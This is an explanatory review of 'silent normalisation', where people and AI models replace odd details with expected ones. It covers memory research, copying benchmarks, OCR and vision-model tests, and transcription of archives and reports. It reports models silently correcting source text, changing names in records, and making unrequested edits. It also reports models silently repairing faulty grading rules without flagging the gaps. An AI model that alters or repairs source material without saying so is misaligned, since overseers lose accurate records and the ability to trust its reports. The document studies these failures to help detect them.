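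William Brewer and James Treyens found a similar effect with objects in 1981. They left 30 students in an office for 35 seconds, took them to another room and unexpectedly asked them to list what they had seen. Nine students remembered books, though the office had none.

In these experiments, people add something expected, which is not quite the same as replacing something odd. A student who adds "sleep" to a list may still remember all the other words. Evidence about replacement has to come from how people remember the odd items themselves.

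### When an odd detail survives

Van Selst adds that the students in the office tended to forget objects that did not belong there, such as a skull, which is consistent with the view that expectation decides what people remember. But in 1989 Kathy Pezdek and colleagues showed people an office and a preschool classroom, each containing some objects that fitted the room and some that did not, and people remembered the out-of-place objects better.

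In a 1933 study, Hedwig von Restorff gave people lists in which one item differed in kind from the rest, such as a number among nonsense syllables, and they remembered that item especially well. The effect appeared even when the item came near the start of the list, before people had much reason to find it surprising. The item's contrast with its neighbours therefore seems to have been enough to make it memorable.

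Two reviews in 1992 pooled experiments on memory for information that contradicted people's expectations. Krystyna Rojahn and Thomas Pettigrew found that people remembered such information slightly better overall. Charles Stangor and David McMillan also found that people recalled it better than information that confirmed their expectations. In recognition tests, however, people scored higher on the expected information until the scores were corrected for guessing, which reversed the result.

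The correction makes sense for a psychologist who wants to measure memory, but an overseer receives the uncorrected report. Suppose that a person retrieves the true detail with probability r and, when this fails, fills in the expected detail with probability g. Then:

P(correct report of an expected detail) = r + (1 − r) × g

P(correct report of an odd detail) = r

If people remember 30% of expected details (r = 0.3) and 50% of odd ones (r = 0.5), and fill half of the gaps with what they expected (g = 0.5), they will report 65% of the expected details correctly but only 50% of the odd ones. They will replace another 25% of the odd details with what they expected and leave the remaining 25% blank. People can therefore remember odd details better and still silently normalise many of them.

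Many odd details survived in Bartlett's own results. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, point out that he saw people in the chains of drawings strongly tend to keep trivial or disconnected details. One woman still recalled two of the proper names from "The War of the Ghosts" about ten years later. On a visit to southern Africa, Bartlett met a Swazi herdsman who could give the exact details of past cattle sales. Someone less interested in cattle would presumably have remembered only the gist.

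Ost and Costall argue that Bartlett left such exceptions out of his summaries to tell a more coherent story, and that textbook writers then relied on those summaries. They think his theory predicts that an unfamiliar detail will change if it can be made to fit what a person knows, and will survive largely unchanged if it can't.

This explains some of the differences within the story. People easily take a canoe for a boat, while the black thing resembles nothing in particular, and it lasted in the chain until someone thought of it as a soul. The theory is less able to explain why Egulac and Kalama usually vanished, since they resembled nothing familiar either. This may be because, in Wagoner's account, people dropped details that seemed irrelevant to the story as a whole. The black thing was hard to drop because it came just before the man's death.

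If the same holds for logs, readers are more likely to replace a slightly odd detail than a bizarre one. "Biling-db-2" is so close to "billing-db-2" that a reader may not notice the difference. A completely strange server name would attract attention, but a reader who thought it unimportant might leave it out.

Surprising details can also lose their advantage as a story is passed from person to person. In 2000 Yoshihisa Kashima sent a story about a man and a woman through chains of five people. People near the start tended to reproduce the details that contradicted gender stereotypes, but by the end the stereotypical details were surviving better. This may be because everyone in the chain has to notice and remember a surprising detail for it to survive, whereas anyone can supply a stereotypical one even if it was missing from the version they received.

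Details that survive retelling can still become inaccurate. In the 1940s Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had people pass on a description of a picture in which a white man held a razor near a Black man in a subway car. People always kept the razor in the description, but in more than half of the experiments they moved it to the Black man's hand.

### What changes when the source stays in view

Bartlett's participants retold the story from memory, but a language model copying a log can still consult it. Researchers have also tested language models on lists like Deese's. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports that larger models answered almost perfectly about the missing words, while smaller models were less accurate. In the human study it used for comparison, people wrongly recognised the missing word 70% of the time. The researchers suggest that the models encode the words more reliably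 than human short-term memory does. Being able to consult the list while answering would have much the same effect.

The same illusion occurs in a system that has only an approximate record of meaning. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) used a retrieval model, which represents each word as 1,024 numbers so that related words lie close together. The researchers counted a test word as familiar if it lay close enough to the words on a word list. Even with the threshold set to reject every unrelated word, the system accepted the related word missing from the list 58.3% of the time. In practice, a retrieval system usually also keeps the original text, so a user can check the exact words.

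*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* describes another experiment, closer to Bartlett's own. The researchers compressed "The War of the Ghosts", had the small language model Mistral 7B reconstruct it, and trained the model on its own reconstruction. When they then gave the model the opening words and let it continue from what it had learned, the result was more distorted than the first reconstruction. They call this an "approximation of an approximation", which would also describe a summary of a summary.

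People and models retell stories differently in other respects. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reached the finding in its title by comparing the two in chains of retellings like Bartlett's. Error rates from human retelling therefore apply to models no better than scribes' error rates do.

The human experiments are most relevant to the handoff summaries that AI agents write for themselves. If a summary changes a server name and the agent can no longer consult the original, instructing the agent to be accurate cannot recover the name. Similarly, strict instructions made no difference to Bergman and Roediger's participants after a week. Direct copying is a different task, and the results from word lists suggest that strong models should do well at it.

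Even with the source in view, people can misread it. In an early experiment on perception, Bartlett showed people pictures for a fraction of a second. One picture included a gate with an almost illegible notice beside it, and 80% of the participants read the notice as a warning to trespassers. Their expectations affected what they saw before they had anything to remember. A similar problem arises when a model reads a blurred scan, but not when it receives a log as clean text.

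People may also fail to correct their memory of a text when they hear the original again. In a 1955 study, Harry Kay reread the original story aloud after each of his participants' attempts to recall it, so that they could hear their mistakes. Over six sessions, they mostly kept repeating their own first version. A language model may not do the same, but researchers could test for this in an agent that keeps both a summary and the raw log.

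## Do language models change odd wording when told to copy text exactly?

Older language models often corrected small mistakes in sentences they were supposed to repeat, and larger models did this more than smaller ones. Models from 2026 copy long random strings almost perfectly but still fail on repetitive ones, apparently because they lose their place. All these tests used typed text with nothing blurred or missing, so a perfect copy was possible. Neither finding shows how often a current model would change an odd name like "biling-db-2" in an otherwise ordinary log.

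### Larger models corrected more

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get bigger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 entries. One of them, Resisting Correction, tests for silent normalisation directly.

The prompt tells the model to repeat its input and shows a few ordinary sentences with exact copies. It then gives a sentence with a small error, such as a typo, a plural in place of a singular, or a changed word in a famous quotation. One such sentence, about larger models, includes the words "will follow prios over directions". The prompt supplies the start of the copy, up to "follow", and the model scores a point if it gives "prios" a higher probability than "priors". Guessing would be right half the time. People who tried a sample of the task got every answer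 right.

Small models typically chose the misspelling, as instructed, and larger ones chose it less often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a model draws on both its training and its prompt, and that larger models rely more on training. If so, the small models resemble the Claromontanus scribes copying Greek, the language they knew less well.

Training models to follow instructions seemed to make the problem worse. Performance declined more steeply with model size in two families trained this way, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. This is surprising because the task is to follow a very simple instruction. However, the Anthropic models were trained for dialogue, and the testers did not format the prompts as dialogue, which may have affected the result.

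The published example is also weak because its sample sentences contain no mistakes, so copying them and proofreading them would produce the same output. Only the word "repeat" indicates that the model should copy rather than correct.

In Memo Trap, a second winning task, the model has to give a familiar saying a new ending. For example, it must finish "Absence makes the heart grow" so that the last word is "heavy", and the usual "fonder" counts as wrong. Accuracy fell as models got larger in nearly every model family, and GPT-4 did worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model. Memo Trap is weaker evidence about copying because the model has no source text to reproduce. The word "fonder" might also have been the start of a longer ending that included "heavy".

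### The trend partly reversed

In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested larger models on the 11 tasks. Their largest had 540 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained with five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As models grew, performance kept falling on only four tasks. It fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one.

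One of the contest's organisers objected to an early draft because it had altered some of the tasks. Some prompts now included a worked example, a large hint that the originals lacked, and another task had fewer of the misleading examples that had made it hard. Wei's team revised the evaluation and the organiser accepted it. After the revision, two of the four tasks then under study still showed reversals, down from three.

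Accuracy on Resisting Correction did rise again with model size, though not by much. McKenzie and colleagues saw signs of a U shape in four model families, including PaLM, the family Wei's team had tested. DeepMind's Chinchilla was the only one of the four in which the largest model was more accurate than the smallest. Accuracy on Memo Trap barely recovered.

Wei and colleagues explain the U shape by "distractor tasks", easier tasks that a model may do instead of the one it was given. On this account, a small model copies "prios" because it can't detect the mistake. A medium-sized model detects the mistake and corrects it, because correction is the more familiar task. A large enough model also detects the mistake, but can follow the instruction to leave it alone. If that is right, the problem should shrink as models improve, at least when the instruction is clear. But the largest models in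 these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how large the problem is now.

### Losing the place in a repetitive string

The best-known copying failures of 2026 may have little to do with odd wording. In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested how accurately GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-Plus copied strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols, well within the models' input limits. They ran Gemini with little written reasoning, and DeepSeek and Qwen with none. They built one kind of string by writing a short string twice with a random symbol in between, then doing the same with the result until it was long enough. They also asked the models to copy 200 to 500 readings from a simulated instrument, such as a pendulum, into a Python list, as an agent might before drawing a chart. All five models became less accurate as the input grew.

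Another experiment tested GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen on strings with different amounts of repetition. The researchers repeated a random block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped each symbol with a fixed probability. A higher probability left less of the repeating pattern intact. All three models copied less accurately when more of the pattern survived.

Wen and colleagues conjecture that models mix two methods of copying. One is to copy by position, finding the 500th symbol of the source to write the 500th symbol of the copy. The other is to copy by context, finding where the last few symbols written appear in the source and copying whatever comes next. The second method works well in ordinary prose, where a run of several words rarely occurs twice. In a repetitive string, the same few symbols occur in many places and the model can continue from the wrong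 one, as scribes did when they skipped between similar endings.

A model could avoid this by relying on position alone, but the usual way of representing position makes that hard to learn. Most current models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes how far apart two tokens are. When a model copies a string of 300 symbols, each symbol's source is about 300 places back. For a string of 2,000 it is about 2,000 places back, so no single distance works for every string. Wen's team proved that a one-layer model with this kind of position code cannot copy every string of up to five symbols, even when the strings use only two different symbols. Two layers are enough in principle, and the researchers infer that large models can copy by position but that training steers them away from it.

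Their remedy is to give each token a row and a column instead of a single position, with a new row at every line break. If the source is on one line and the copy on the next, each symbol's source is always in the row above and at a fixed column offset, however long the string is. They trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters this way, then had them practise copying strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The largest model copied 92% of strings four times that length without an error, while an otherwise identical model with standard RoPE copied none. The two models scored about the same on common-sense questions. The method needs line breaks in the right places, although the team also describes a version that learns where to start a new row. It changes how a model is built and trained, so it can't be added to an existing model through an instruction.

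### Are these errors normalisation?

The repeated-block test could have measured normalisation, because each flipped symbol is an exception to a pattern. Suppose the block is "abba" and one repetition has been changed to "abbb". A model that normalises would write "abba" there and copy everything else correctly, whereas a model that loses its place would skip or repeat a block, making the output the wrong length or putting the exceptions in the wrong positions. Wen's team counted a copy as correct only if it matched the source exactly, so the score doesn't distinguish between these errors.

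The trend in the scores still offers a clue. If a model restores each exception to the pattern with probability r, independently of the others, its chance of copying a string with k exceptions perfectly is:

P(perfect copy) = (1 − r)ᵏ

With a block of four symbols, the flip probabilities ranged from 2% to 25%, which gives about 20 to 250 exceptions per string. Accuracy was lowest when there were the fewest exceptions. If normalisation had caused the errors, accuracy should have been lowest when there were the most, because each exception is another chance to normalise. Models may be more likely to correct rarer exceptions, but r, the chance of correcting each one, would have to be about twelve times as high with 20 exceptions as with 250 just to keep accuracy level, and higher still to make it fall. The simpler explanation is that the models lost their place in the string.

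In a real log, however, the two kinds of error can produce the same result. Suppose a log mentions "connected to billing-db-2" fifty times and "connected to biling-db-2" once. A model that copies by context will look for earlier uses of "connected to", and nearly all of them continue with "billing". If it loses its place there, it will write the common name because of the pattern in the document, even if its training gave it no preference between the two. This resembles the scribes' habit of harmonising a passage with its immediate surroundings.

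### Why random strings are easier

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lower-case letters. The models made almost no mistakes when the letters were random. When the string consisted of long runs of one letter, or of a single letter throughout, they often wrote far too much or stopped too soon. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 69 of the 250 single-letter strings, but never for a random one. To copy 300 identical letters, a model has to keep track of how many it has written, and the letters themselves contain no information about that.

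The models' success with random strings offers some reassurance to anyone who relies on them to preserve odd wording. A string of 3,000 random letters is much less probable than any misspelt server name, yet the models copied it correctly, so low probability alone does not cause errors.

A test with random strings leaves out the case where normalisation is most likely, which is when the text resembles something more familiar. At each step in a random string, 25 other letters are about as likely as the right one, so there is no more expected version for a model to change it to. "Biling", by contrast, is one letter away from a common word. Bartlett's participants likewise tended to change details that resembled something familiar.

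### Plausible mistakes in contracts, papers and code

Zhang and colleagues used more realistic material. Their models had to find and reproduce clauses from company contracts, passages from medical papers, pieces of Python code, and random strings resembling server login keys. An answer with even one wrong character counted as wrong. The two main errors were writing a plausible but wrong token in the middle of a passage and copying past the point where the passage should have ended.

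The table shows the percentage of perfect answers from the small model Qwen3-8B in three conditions. CopyGen is an add-on by Zhang's team that controls when the model starts and stops copying, and adjusts the scores when the right token and the highest-scoring wrong token are nearly tied. Fine-tuning is extra training on examples of the task.

| Material | Standard model | With CopyGen | After fine-tuning |
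|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Contracts | 16.3% | 34.8% | 96.5% |
| Medical papers | 77.2% | 86.2% | 94.5% |
| Code | 80.4% | 96.5% | 97.8% |
| Random keys | 67.2% | 90.4% | 90.0% |

The contract task tested more than copying, because the model also had to choose the right clause and put it in a particular format. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 56.0%. Fine-tuning raised Qwen's score from 16.3% to 96.5%, which suggests that most of the failures came from not knowing exactly what to extract. The random keys test copying more directly, and on those CopyGen alone removed most of the errors. This fits the earlier finding that mistakes cluster where two tokens have nearly equal scores.

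In this study, a wrong token counts as "plausible" if the model gave it a high score, even if it is no more ordinary than the original. In one case, the model wrote "Ipv" when copying a key that contained "IPv". If anything, "IPv" is the more familiar of the two, since it begins the names of the internet protocols IPv4 and IPv6. The study shows that models can replace a token without any visible sign of trouble, but it does not measure how many replacements moved towards expected wording.

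The results from Wen, Guo and Zhang and their teams cannot replace a modern version of Resisting Correction, because they did not plant misspellings, look-alike names or dialect spellings in ordinary sentences. Researchers could easily run such a test. They could take real logs, change some names so that each is one letter away from a common word, change others so that they resemble nothing, and leave the rest alone, then ask a model for an exact copy and compare the error rates for the three groups. If the model changed the names close to common words more often than the other names, and usually into the common word, it would be normalising. Since Gemini-3-Flash restored none of the scrambled words in Lee and colleagues' images, the best models can probably preserve such words in typed text too, though a scrambled word is easier to notice than one missing letter.

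### Changes that nobody asked for

Copying is often combined with editing. For example, an engineer might ask for a log with all customer names replaced by codes and everything else unchanged. Kutomanov (2026) studied a simplified version of this task in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*. Seven models, most of them small, received a text of unrelated words and a list of rules, each for replacing one word with another. Kutomanov counted a "misfire" when a model put a replacement word where no rule required it.

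Misfires became more common in all seven models as the share of words that needed replacing went up. From the lowest share to a text in which every word needed replacing, the fitted odds of a misfire doubled in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and rose more than 17,000-fold in Nemotron 3 Ultra. In an earlier set of answers from GPT-4o mini, two-thirds of those with wrongly replaced words also had every required replacement correct, so someone who checked only whether the model had followed the rules would have passed them.

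These changes shift the text towards words the prompt has just introduced, so they are not quite silent normalisation, but they are just as hard to see in the finished copy. Kutomanov's work also shows that a line-by-line comparison can easily mislead. When he compared GPT-4o mini's answers with the correct text this way, 74% of the words that seemed damaged came after the point where the model had lost the structure of the text. Most of the apparent substitutions may therefore have been misplaced words.

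Kutomanov also summarises a study by Zhu and colleagues in which stronger models repaired faulty code. GPT-5.5 fixed 82.3% of the programs but made more than four times as many unnecessary changes as Claude Opus 4.7. An explicit instruction to preserve the original code cut the average amount of unnecessary editing by about a third.

### Repairing a faulty rule without saying so

A model may also have to apply a text that contains a mistake, and it can either report the problem or act as if the text made sense. Rovai and Rovai (2026), in *One Scale, Four Texts*, tested this with four published texts for grading the eye disease diabetic retinopathy. They had checked more than 1.4 billion combinations of symptoms by computer and found some that no grade covers and others that fit several grades.

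One gap in the English text is that, read literally, it gives no grade to an eye whose only abnormality is a hard exudate (a yellow deposit) away from the centre of the retina. The lowest grade is for eyes with no signs of the disease, and the next grade accepts an exudate only if there are other signs. A human grader would probably pick one of the two without noticing the problem.

The experiment had 140 items, each with the original text and a description of an eye. The models could answer with a grade, "none" or "several". One version of the prompt told them to apply the text exactly as written, and the other asked them to act as an experienced grader. Thirteen items had no valid grade and 27 had more than one, so a single grade on any of these 40 was a silent repair. Another 45 were ordinary items with one correct grade, and the answers to the remaining 55 depended on how the text was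 interpreted.

| Model | Written reasoning | Silent repairs when told to read literally (of 40) | Silent repairs in the role of an expert (of 40) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Off | 34 | 34 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | On | 12 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 37 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 31 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | On | 11 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | On | 6 | 13 |

The models differed greatly. Without written reasoning, Qwen and Haiku repaired nearly every faulty item, even when told to read literally. Opus reported all 13 gaps under both prompts and made repairs only where several grades applied. Reasoning helped Qwen a great deal and Haiku only a little. Reasoning can't fully explain why Sonnet and Opus did better, because Haiku with reasoning still repaired about three-quarters of the faulty items. On the 45 ordinary items, however, Opus got four or five wrong, while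 Qwen without reasoning got them all right.

The model had to make a decision rather than reproduce the text, so the task differs from copying. It may also make the models look better than they are, because the prompt offered "none" and "several" as possible answers, which reminded them that the source might be faulty. A model writing a report gets no such reminder. With only 40 faulty items and one answer from each Claude model per item and prompt, small differences mean little.

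The effect of the prompt on the two strongest models is harder to dismiss. Sonnet and Opus made about twice as many silent repairs when told to act as an expert as when told to read literally. A hospital may want some of these repairs, since experts are supposed to use judgement. But an engineer who asks a model to review a log "as an experienced analyst" may also lead it to silently repair the log.

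## Do models that transcribe images and speech write what is there or what they expect?

These models mostly write what is there. In a test of 15 systems on page images, no system restored more than about 5% of scrambled English words to their normal spelling, and the traditional OCR programs restored none. But when models do change something, they often write a plausible word, name or number, and the change barely affects the average error rate. Speech recognisers depart further from their source. Some leave out over 90% of a speaker's hesitations, and some write sentences when nobody is speaking.

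A model that copies typed text receives the exact characters. When it transcribes a page image or a recording, it first has to work out what the characters or words are, so its language prior can affect the copy both when it identifies them and when it writes them out.

### Altered words on a clean page

Lee and colleagues built their benchmark, FaithC4, to distinguish correcting from misreading. They took 1,455 web texts (500 English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean), altered about 5% of the characters, and turned each text into a single-page image. Every character was legible, so a perfect copy was possible.

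The researchers altered the texts in three ways. Scrambling shuffled the inner letters of a word, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". Visual substitution swapped letters for similar-looking ones ("stsndord"). Random substitution replaced every letter ("xkpmewqi"). Chinese pages had no scrambled version, because Chinese does not put spaces between words. The prompt for the general-purpose models asked for all the text on the page and didn't mention errors.

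On English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR, by at most 0.72 percentage points. The rate rose by up to 3.42 points for vision-language models specialised in documents and by up to 6.90 points for general-purpose ones, although the rise for Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model, was at most 0.23 points. Lee and colleagues attribute the ordering of the three groups to the strength of each system's language prior. But on unaltered Korean pages, Tesseract had a word error rate of 40.10%, against 4.85% for Gemini-3-Flash, so traditional OCR is not a safe choice for every language.

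### How many words did the models restore?

The researchers also sorted the errors on scrambled English words by type. Those that returned the original word made up 27.35% of the total for Qwen3.5-4B and 58.63% for olmOCR-2-7B. The paper at one point describes Qwen's figure as a share of the altered words, but the breakdown has no category for words copied correctly, so these must be shares of the errors. The 58.63% given earlier for olmOCR-2-7B is therefore not the share of scrambled words that it restored. That share is much smaller:

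share of scrambled words restored = share copied wrongly × share of those errors that restored the original

This gives 3.00% × 27.35% ≈ 0.8% for Qwen3.5-4B and 4.81% × 58.63% ≈ 2.8% for olmOCR-2-7B. Both results are approximate and may be slightly too high, because the error rate includes omitted words and the breakdown by type may exclude them.

| System | Scrambled words copied wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words restored | Errors on unaltered pages | Errors on untouched words of scrambled pages |
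|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% | 0.40% | 0.57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% | 0.35% | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% | 0.73% | 2.45% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% | 0.35% | 2.18% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% | 0.40% | 2.93% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% | 0.42% | 3.76% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% | 1.34% | 7.89% |

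More surprisingly, the last two columns show that models also made more errors on unaltered words when other words on the page were scrambled. An English page had about 600 words, about 44 of them scrambled. Qwen3.5-4B restored roughly one scrambled word every three pages, but made about ten additional errors per page on unaltered words. The error rate on unaltered words rose 7.3-fold for Qwen3-VL-4B, the largest increase among general-purpose models, and almost ninefold for the OCR model olmOCR-2-7B.

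So the rise in word error rate mostly reflects damage to ordinary text, and is a poor measure of how often a model normalises. Lee and colleagues suspect that normalisation and this damage have a common cause, since models that restored more words also tended to make more errors elsewhere. They do not break down the errors on untouched words, which could range from a skipped line to a replaced name. A few strange words in a scanned record may make a model's copy of the surrounding text less reliable too.

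### Inside one model

To find out where restoration happens, the researchers examined Qwen3-VL-4B, which processes its input in a series of 36 layers. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked the model to return only that word, once for the original page and once for each altered version. At every fourth layer, and at the last, they measured how similar the model's internal states were for the original and altered pages. A similarity of 1 means that the two states pointed in the same direction.

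The similarity stayed above 0.999 up to the 13th layer. By the last layer it had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for visual substitutions and 0.32 for random letters. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words, 6.0% of the visually altered ones and none of the random strings. It also gave altered words more attention, so their part of the image had more weight in the computation. Near the end of the network, a scrambled word received 1.93 times as much attention as the original. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model registered the alteration but failed to act on it.

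The restored words were mostly those for which scrambling had changed the model's internal state least. The researchers divided the scrambled cases into four equal groups by similarity at the last layer, and 19 of the 20 restorations fell in the most similar group. The paper gives that group's restoration rate as 4.66%, but this appears to be a share of all cases, since there were about 409 in total and 19/409 is 4.65%. Each group had about 102 cases, so the rate within the most similar group was 19/102, or roughly 19%, about four times the printed figure.

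Short scrambled words were restored more often than long ones. Eighteen of the 20 restorations involved words of four to six letters, two involved seven-letter words, and none of the 138 longer words was restored. The paper describes a sharp cutoff between seven and eight letters. Restoration clearly declines with length, but two cases are too few to show exactly where it stops. Scrambling also moves more letters in a long word than in a short one, whereas "biling" lacks only one letter, so a small error in a long name could still be corrected.

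These rates don't apply to whole pages. The model restored 4.9% of the scrambled words when asked for one highlighted word at a time, compared with about 1.2% when it transcribed full pages.

FaithC4 compares systems that differ in many ways besides their language priors. In *LINGUDISTILL*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the prior's effect. They continued training a small vision-language model with guidance from the text-only model it was built from, and compared it with a version trained on the same data without guidance. The guided version did better on language tasks but scored 17.4% lower on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. Basic text recognition barely changed. Most of the loss came from tasks such as finding the right entry on a receipt or form.

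The team then looked at 172 questions that only the guided version got wrong. The guided version had turned nonsense strings into words ("PEAEC" became "peace"), read neighbouring entries instead of the correct ones, rounded numbers and shortened names. This is good evidence that a stronger language prior can cause normalisation, though it comes from one very small model and one training run.

### Asking for an exact copy

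Lee and colleagues also told two models that the page might contain typos and scrambled words, and instructed them not to correct anything. This reduced the rise in word error rate by 30–48%, depending on the model and the alteration.

Part of that reduction came from worse performance on unaltered pages. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the error rate on those pages went up from 0.29% to 0.66%, which makes the rise from there look smaller. Adding the two parts gives the total error rate on scrambled pages:

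- Without the instruction: 0.29% + 2.04% = 2.33%
- With the instruction: 0.66% + 1.07% = 1.73%

The total fell by 26%, not the 48% that the rise alone implies. Across both models and all three alterations, it fell by 10% to 26%. The researchers measured only overall errors in this test, so the instruction may have prevented a larger or smaller share of the restorations. Turning on written reasoning added little, because neither model wrote any reasoning for this task.

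Model size had no consistent effect on how much the alterations impaired transcription. The researchers compared Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 30 billion. The larger models read unaltered pages better, but in both families the alterations affected the 2-billion version least. In the older text-copying contest, by contrast, larger models usually corrected more.

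In a final test, the models had to find product codes, ten-character strings such as "B0CNSR37BD", in 150 real compliance documents. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of real codes found with the share of answers that were right. Small vision-language models working directly from the page had a median F1 of 68.6%. When one program transcribed the page and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then picked out the codes, the median was 93.5%.

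This comparison favours the two-step method, because Claude is much more capable than the small models, which had to read the page and find the codes by themselves. It also provides little evidence about normalisation, because a random code has no familiar form for a model to change it into, and F1 does not distinguish a misread code from a missing one.

### Records of a dictatorship

FaithC4 used clean pages with artificial errors. *When Low CER is Not Enough* tested 17 systems on 175 real pages from a microfilm archive of Uruguay's 1973–1985 military dictatorship. Historians and human-rights investigators use such archives to reconstruct state violence and identify victims.

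Vision-language models did best by the usual measure. Eleven of the 13 had a lower median character error rate than docTR, the best of the traditional programs. Qwen 3.6 with written reasoning had the lowest median, 1.72%, against 5.74% for docTR. But docTR had a slightly lower mean, 10.23% against 11.17%, because Qwen was very accurate on most pages and failed badly on a few. In word errors, Qwen was well ahead on both the mean and the median.

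Models that accepted free-form instructions received a prompt to preserve spelling, accents, abbreviations, dates and numbers, invent nothing, and mark unreadable text as illegible. They did not always comply. Qwen corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but kept the misspelling "permamentes". Several models wrote plausible words for an unreadable patch of the page, and the words differed between models.

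The most serious changes affected names. Models added people to lists of names even where the text was clear, and replaced one person or country with another. Poor image quality cannot explain most of the examples of changed meaning, because the original words were easy to read. Adding a name is invention, but replacing a name with a more familiar one would be silent normalisation. The researchers did not test whether the new names were more common than the old ones. They also did not count these errors, so their examples show that such changes happen in important records, but not how often.

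### Why average error rates hide the problem

Suppose a 2,000-character page mentions a prisoner called Marta Silva. One transcript gives her name as María Silva and has no other errors, so its character error rate is 1/2,000, or 0.05%. Another has 40 misread characters, all in words that remain recognisable, such as "pris0ner", so its rate is 2%. The second transcript has an error rate forty times higher, but a reader could correct most of its errors without the original. A reader of the first would see no sign that the name is wrong.

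Averaging over many pages makes this worse, because thousands of correctly copied ordinary words outweigh a few altered names. It can also hide a model's occasional severe failures, as the median did for the Uruguayan pages.

Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026), in *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, found the same conflict in English books from the eighteenth century onwards. They trained a dedicated text-recognition model, TrOCR, and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 195,000 images of printed lines, with transcripts that kept the original spelling. On some 10,000 new lines, Qwen had the lower character error rate, 0.60% against 1.05% for TrOCR. But it still changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "imploy" to "employ". In another line, "rigorously enforced" became "merely enforced", which nearly reverses the meaning.

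TrOCR's errors usually stayed closer than Qwen's to the shapes on the page and more often produced obvious nonsense. But both models often replaced one real word with another, and the overall proportions of such errors did not clearly differ between them. Vesalainen and colleagues think that Qwen's much lower error rate may outweigh the risk of normalisation even for demanding editorial work, provided that editors know what to look for. That conclusion is reasonable for an editor who checks each page against the scan, but less helpful to an overseer who sees only the transcript.

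### Nine tools and one long report

The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* calls this behaviour "silent normalization". The consortium, which works on accessible reading formats, ran nine conversion tools on the 317-page final report of the inquiry into the 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. It compared about 70,000 words per run, so the two million in the title probably comes from repeated runs.

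Testers found only four errors by Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 when they checked its transcription against the printed page. Their first comparison had shown differences from the reference text in 3.34% of words, but most of these were faults in the reference, which the testers had extracted from text stored inside the PDF. It contained about 478 stray hyphens from line breaks and 175 wrong capitals, as in "COvID-19".

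| Tool | Runs | Genuine changes to the text |
|---|---:|---|
| ABBYY FineReader 14 (traditional OCR, French enabled) | 1 | One: "Utøya" became "Utoya" |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, original prompt | 1 | Four, including "theme" to "them" and the surname "Mae" to "Mac" |
| Gemini Flash 3.5, told to copy verbatim | 5 | None to two per run |
| Marker | 7 | The same seven normalisations in every run, including "denturist" to "dentist", plus some misreadings |
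| Mistral OCR | 5 | "Portapique" to "Portuguese" in every run, among others |
| Equalify Reflow | 5 | "theme" to "them" and about 260 changed quotation marks in every run, plus up to three paraphrases |
| PaddleOCR-VL 1.5 | 5 | Eight to twelve per run, including "disserved" to "dissolved" |

The attacks began in Portapique, so Mistral's change removed a central fact from the record. Equalify Reflow, which has Claude edit a first draft against the page image, once changed "Highway 4" to "Highway 2". In another run, it had a woman "hearing" about the shootings instead of "reading" about them.

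Four errors in 70,000 words is one in 17,500, but few of those words were unusual enough to invite correction. The DAISY Consortium names four typing errors in the original that Marker always corrected: "theme" for "them", "came" for "come", "that" for "than" and "provided" for "provide". With its original prompt, Gemini corrected two of the four. This sample is tiny and probably exaggerates the rate of correction, since the typing errors came to light only because some tool had changed them. Even so, a model can have a very low error rate overall and still correct a large share of the few unusual words in a text.

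The verbatim instruction helped Gemini considerably, and one of its five runs was perfect. The testers concluded that the remaining changes left names and places intact, but their list includes new spellings of two Mi'kmaw place names. The testers may have missed these because few readers know how to spell the names, which may also be why the spellings changed.

### What is an exact transcript of speech?

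People disagree about what a transcript of speech should contain. If somebody says "I, I, uh, li-like it", a verbatim transcript keeps the repetition, the "uh" and the broken word, while a cleaned transcript has "I like it". The cleaned version is easier to read and may suit the minutes of a meeting, but a doctor may need the hesitations as possible signs of a neurological disorder. Leaving them out counts as a silent change only if the reader expected a verbatim record.

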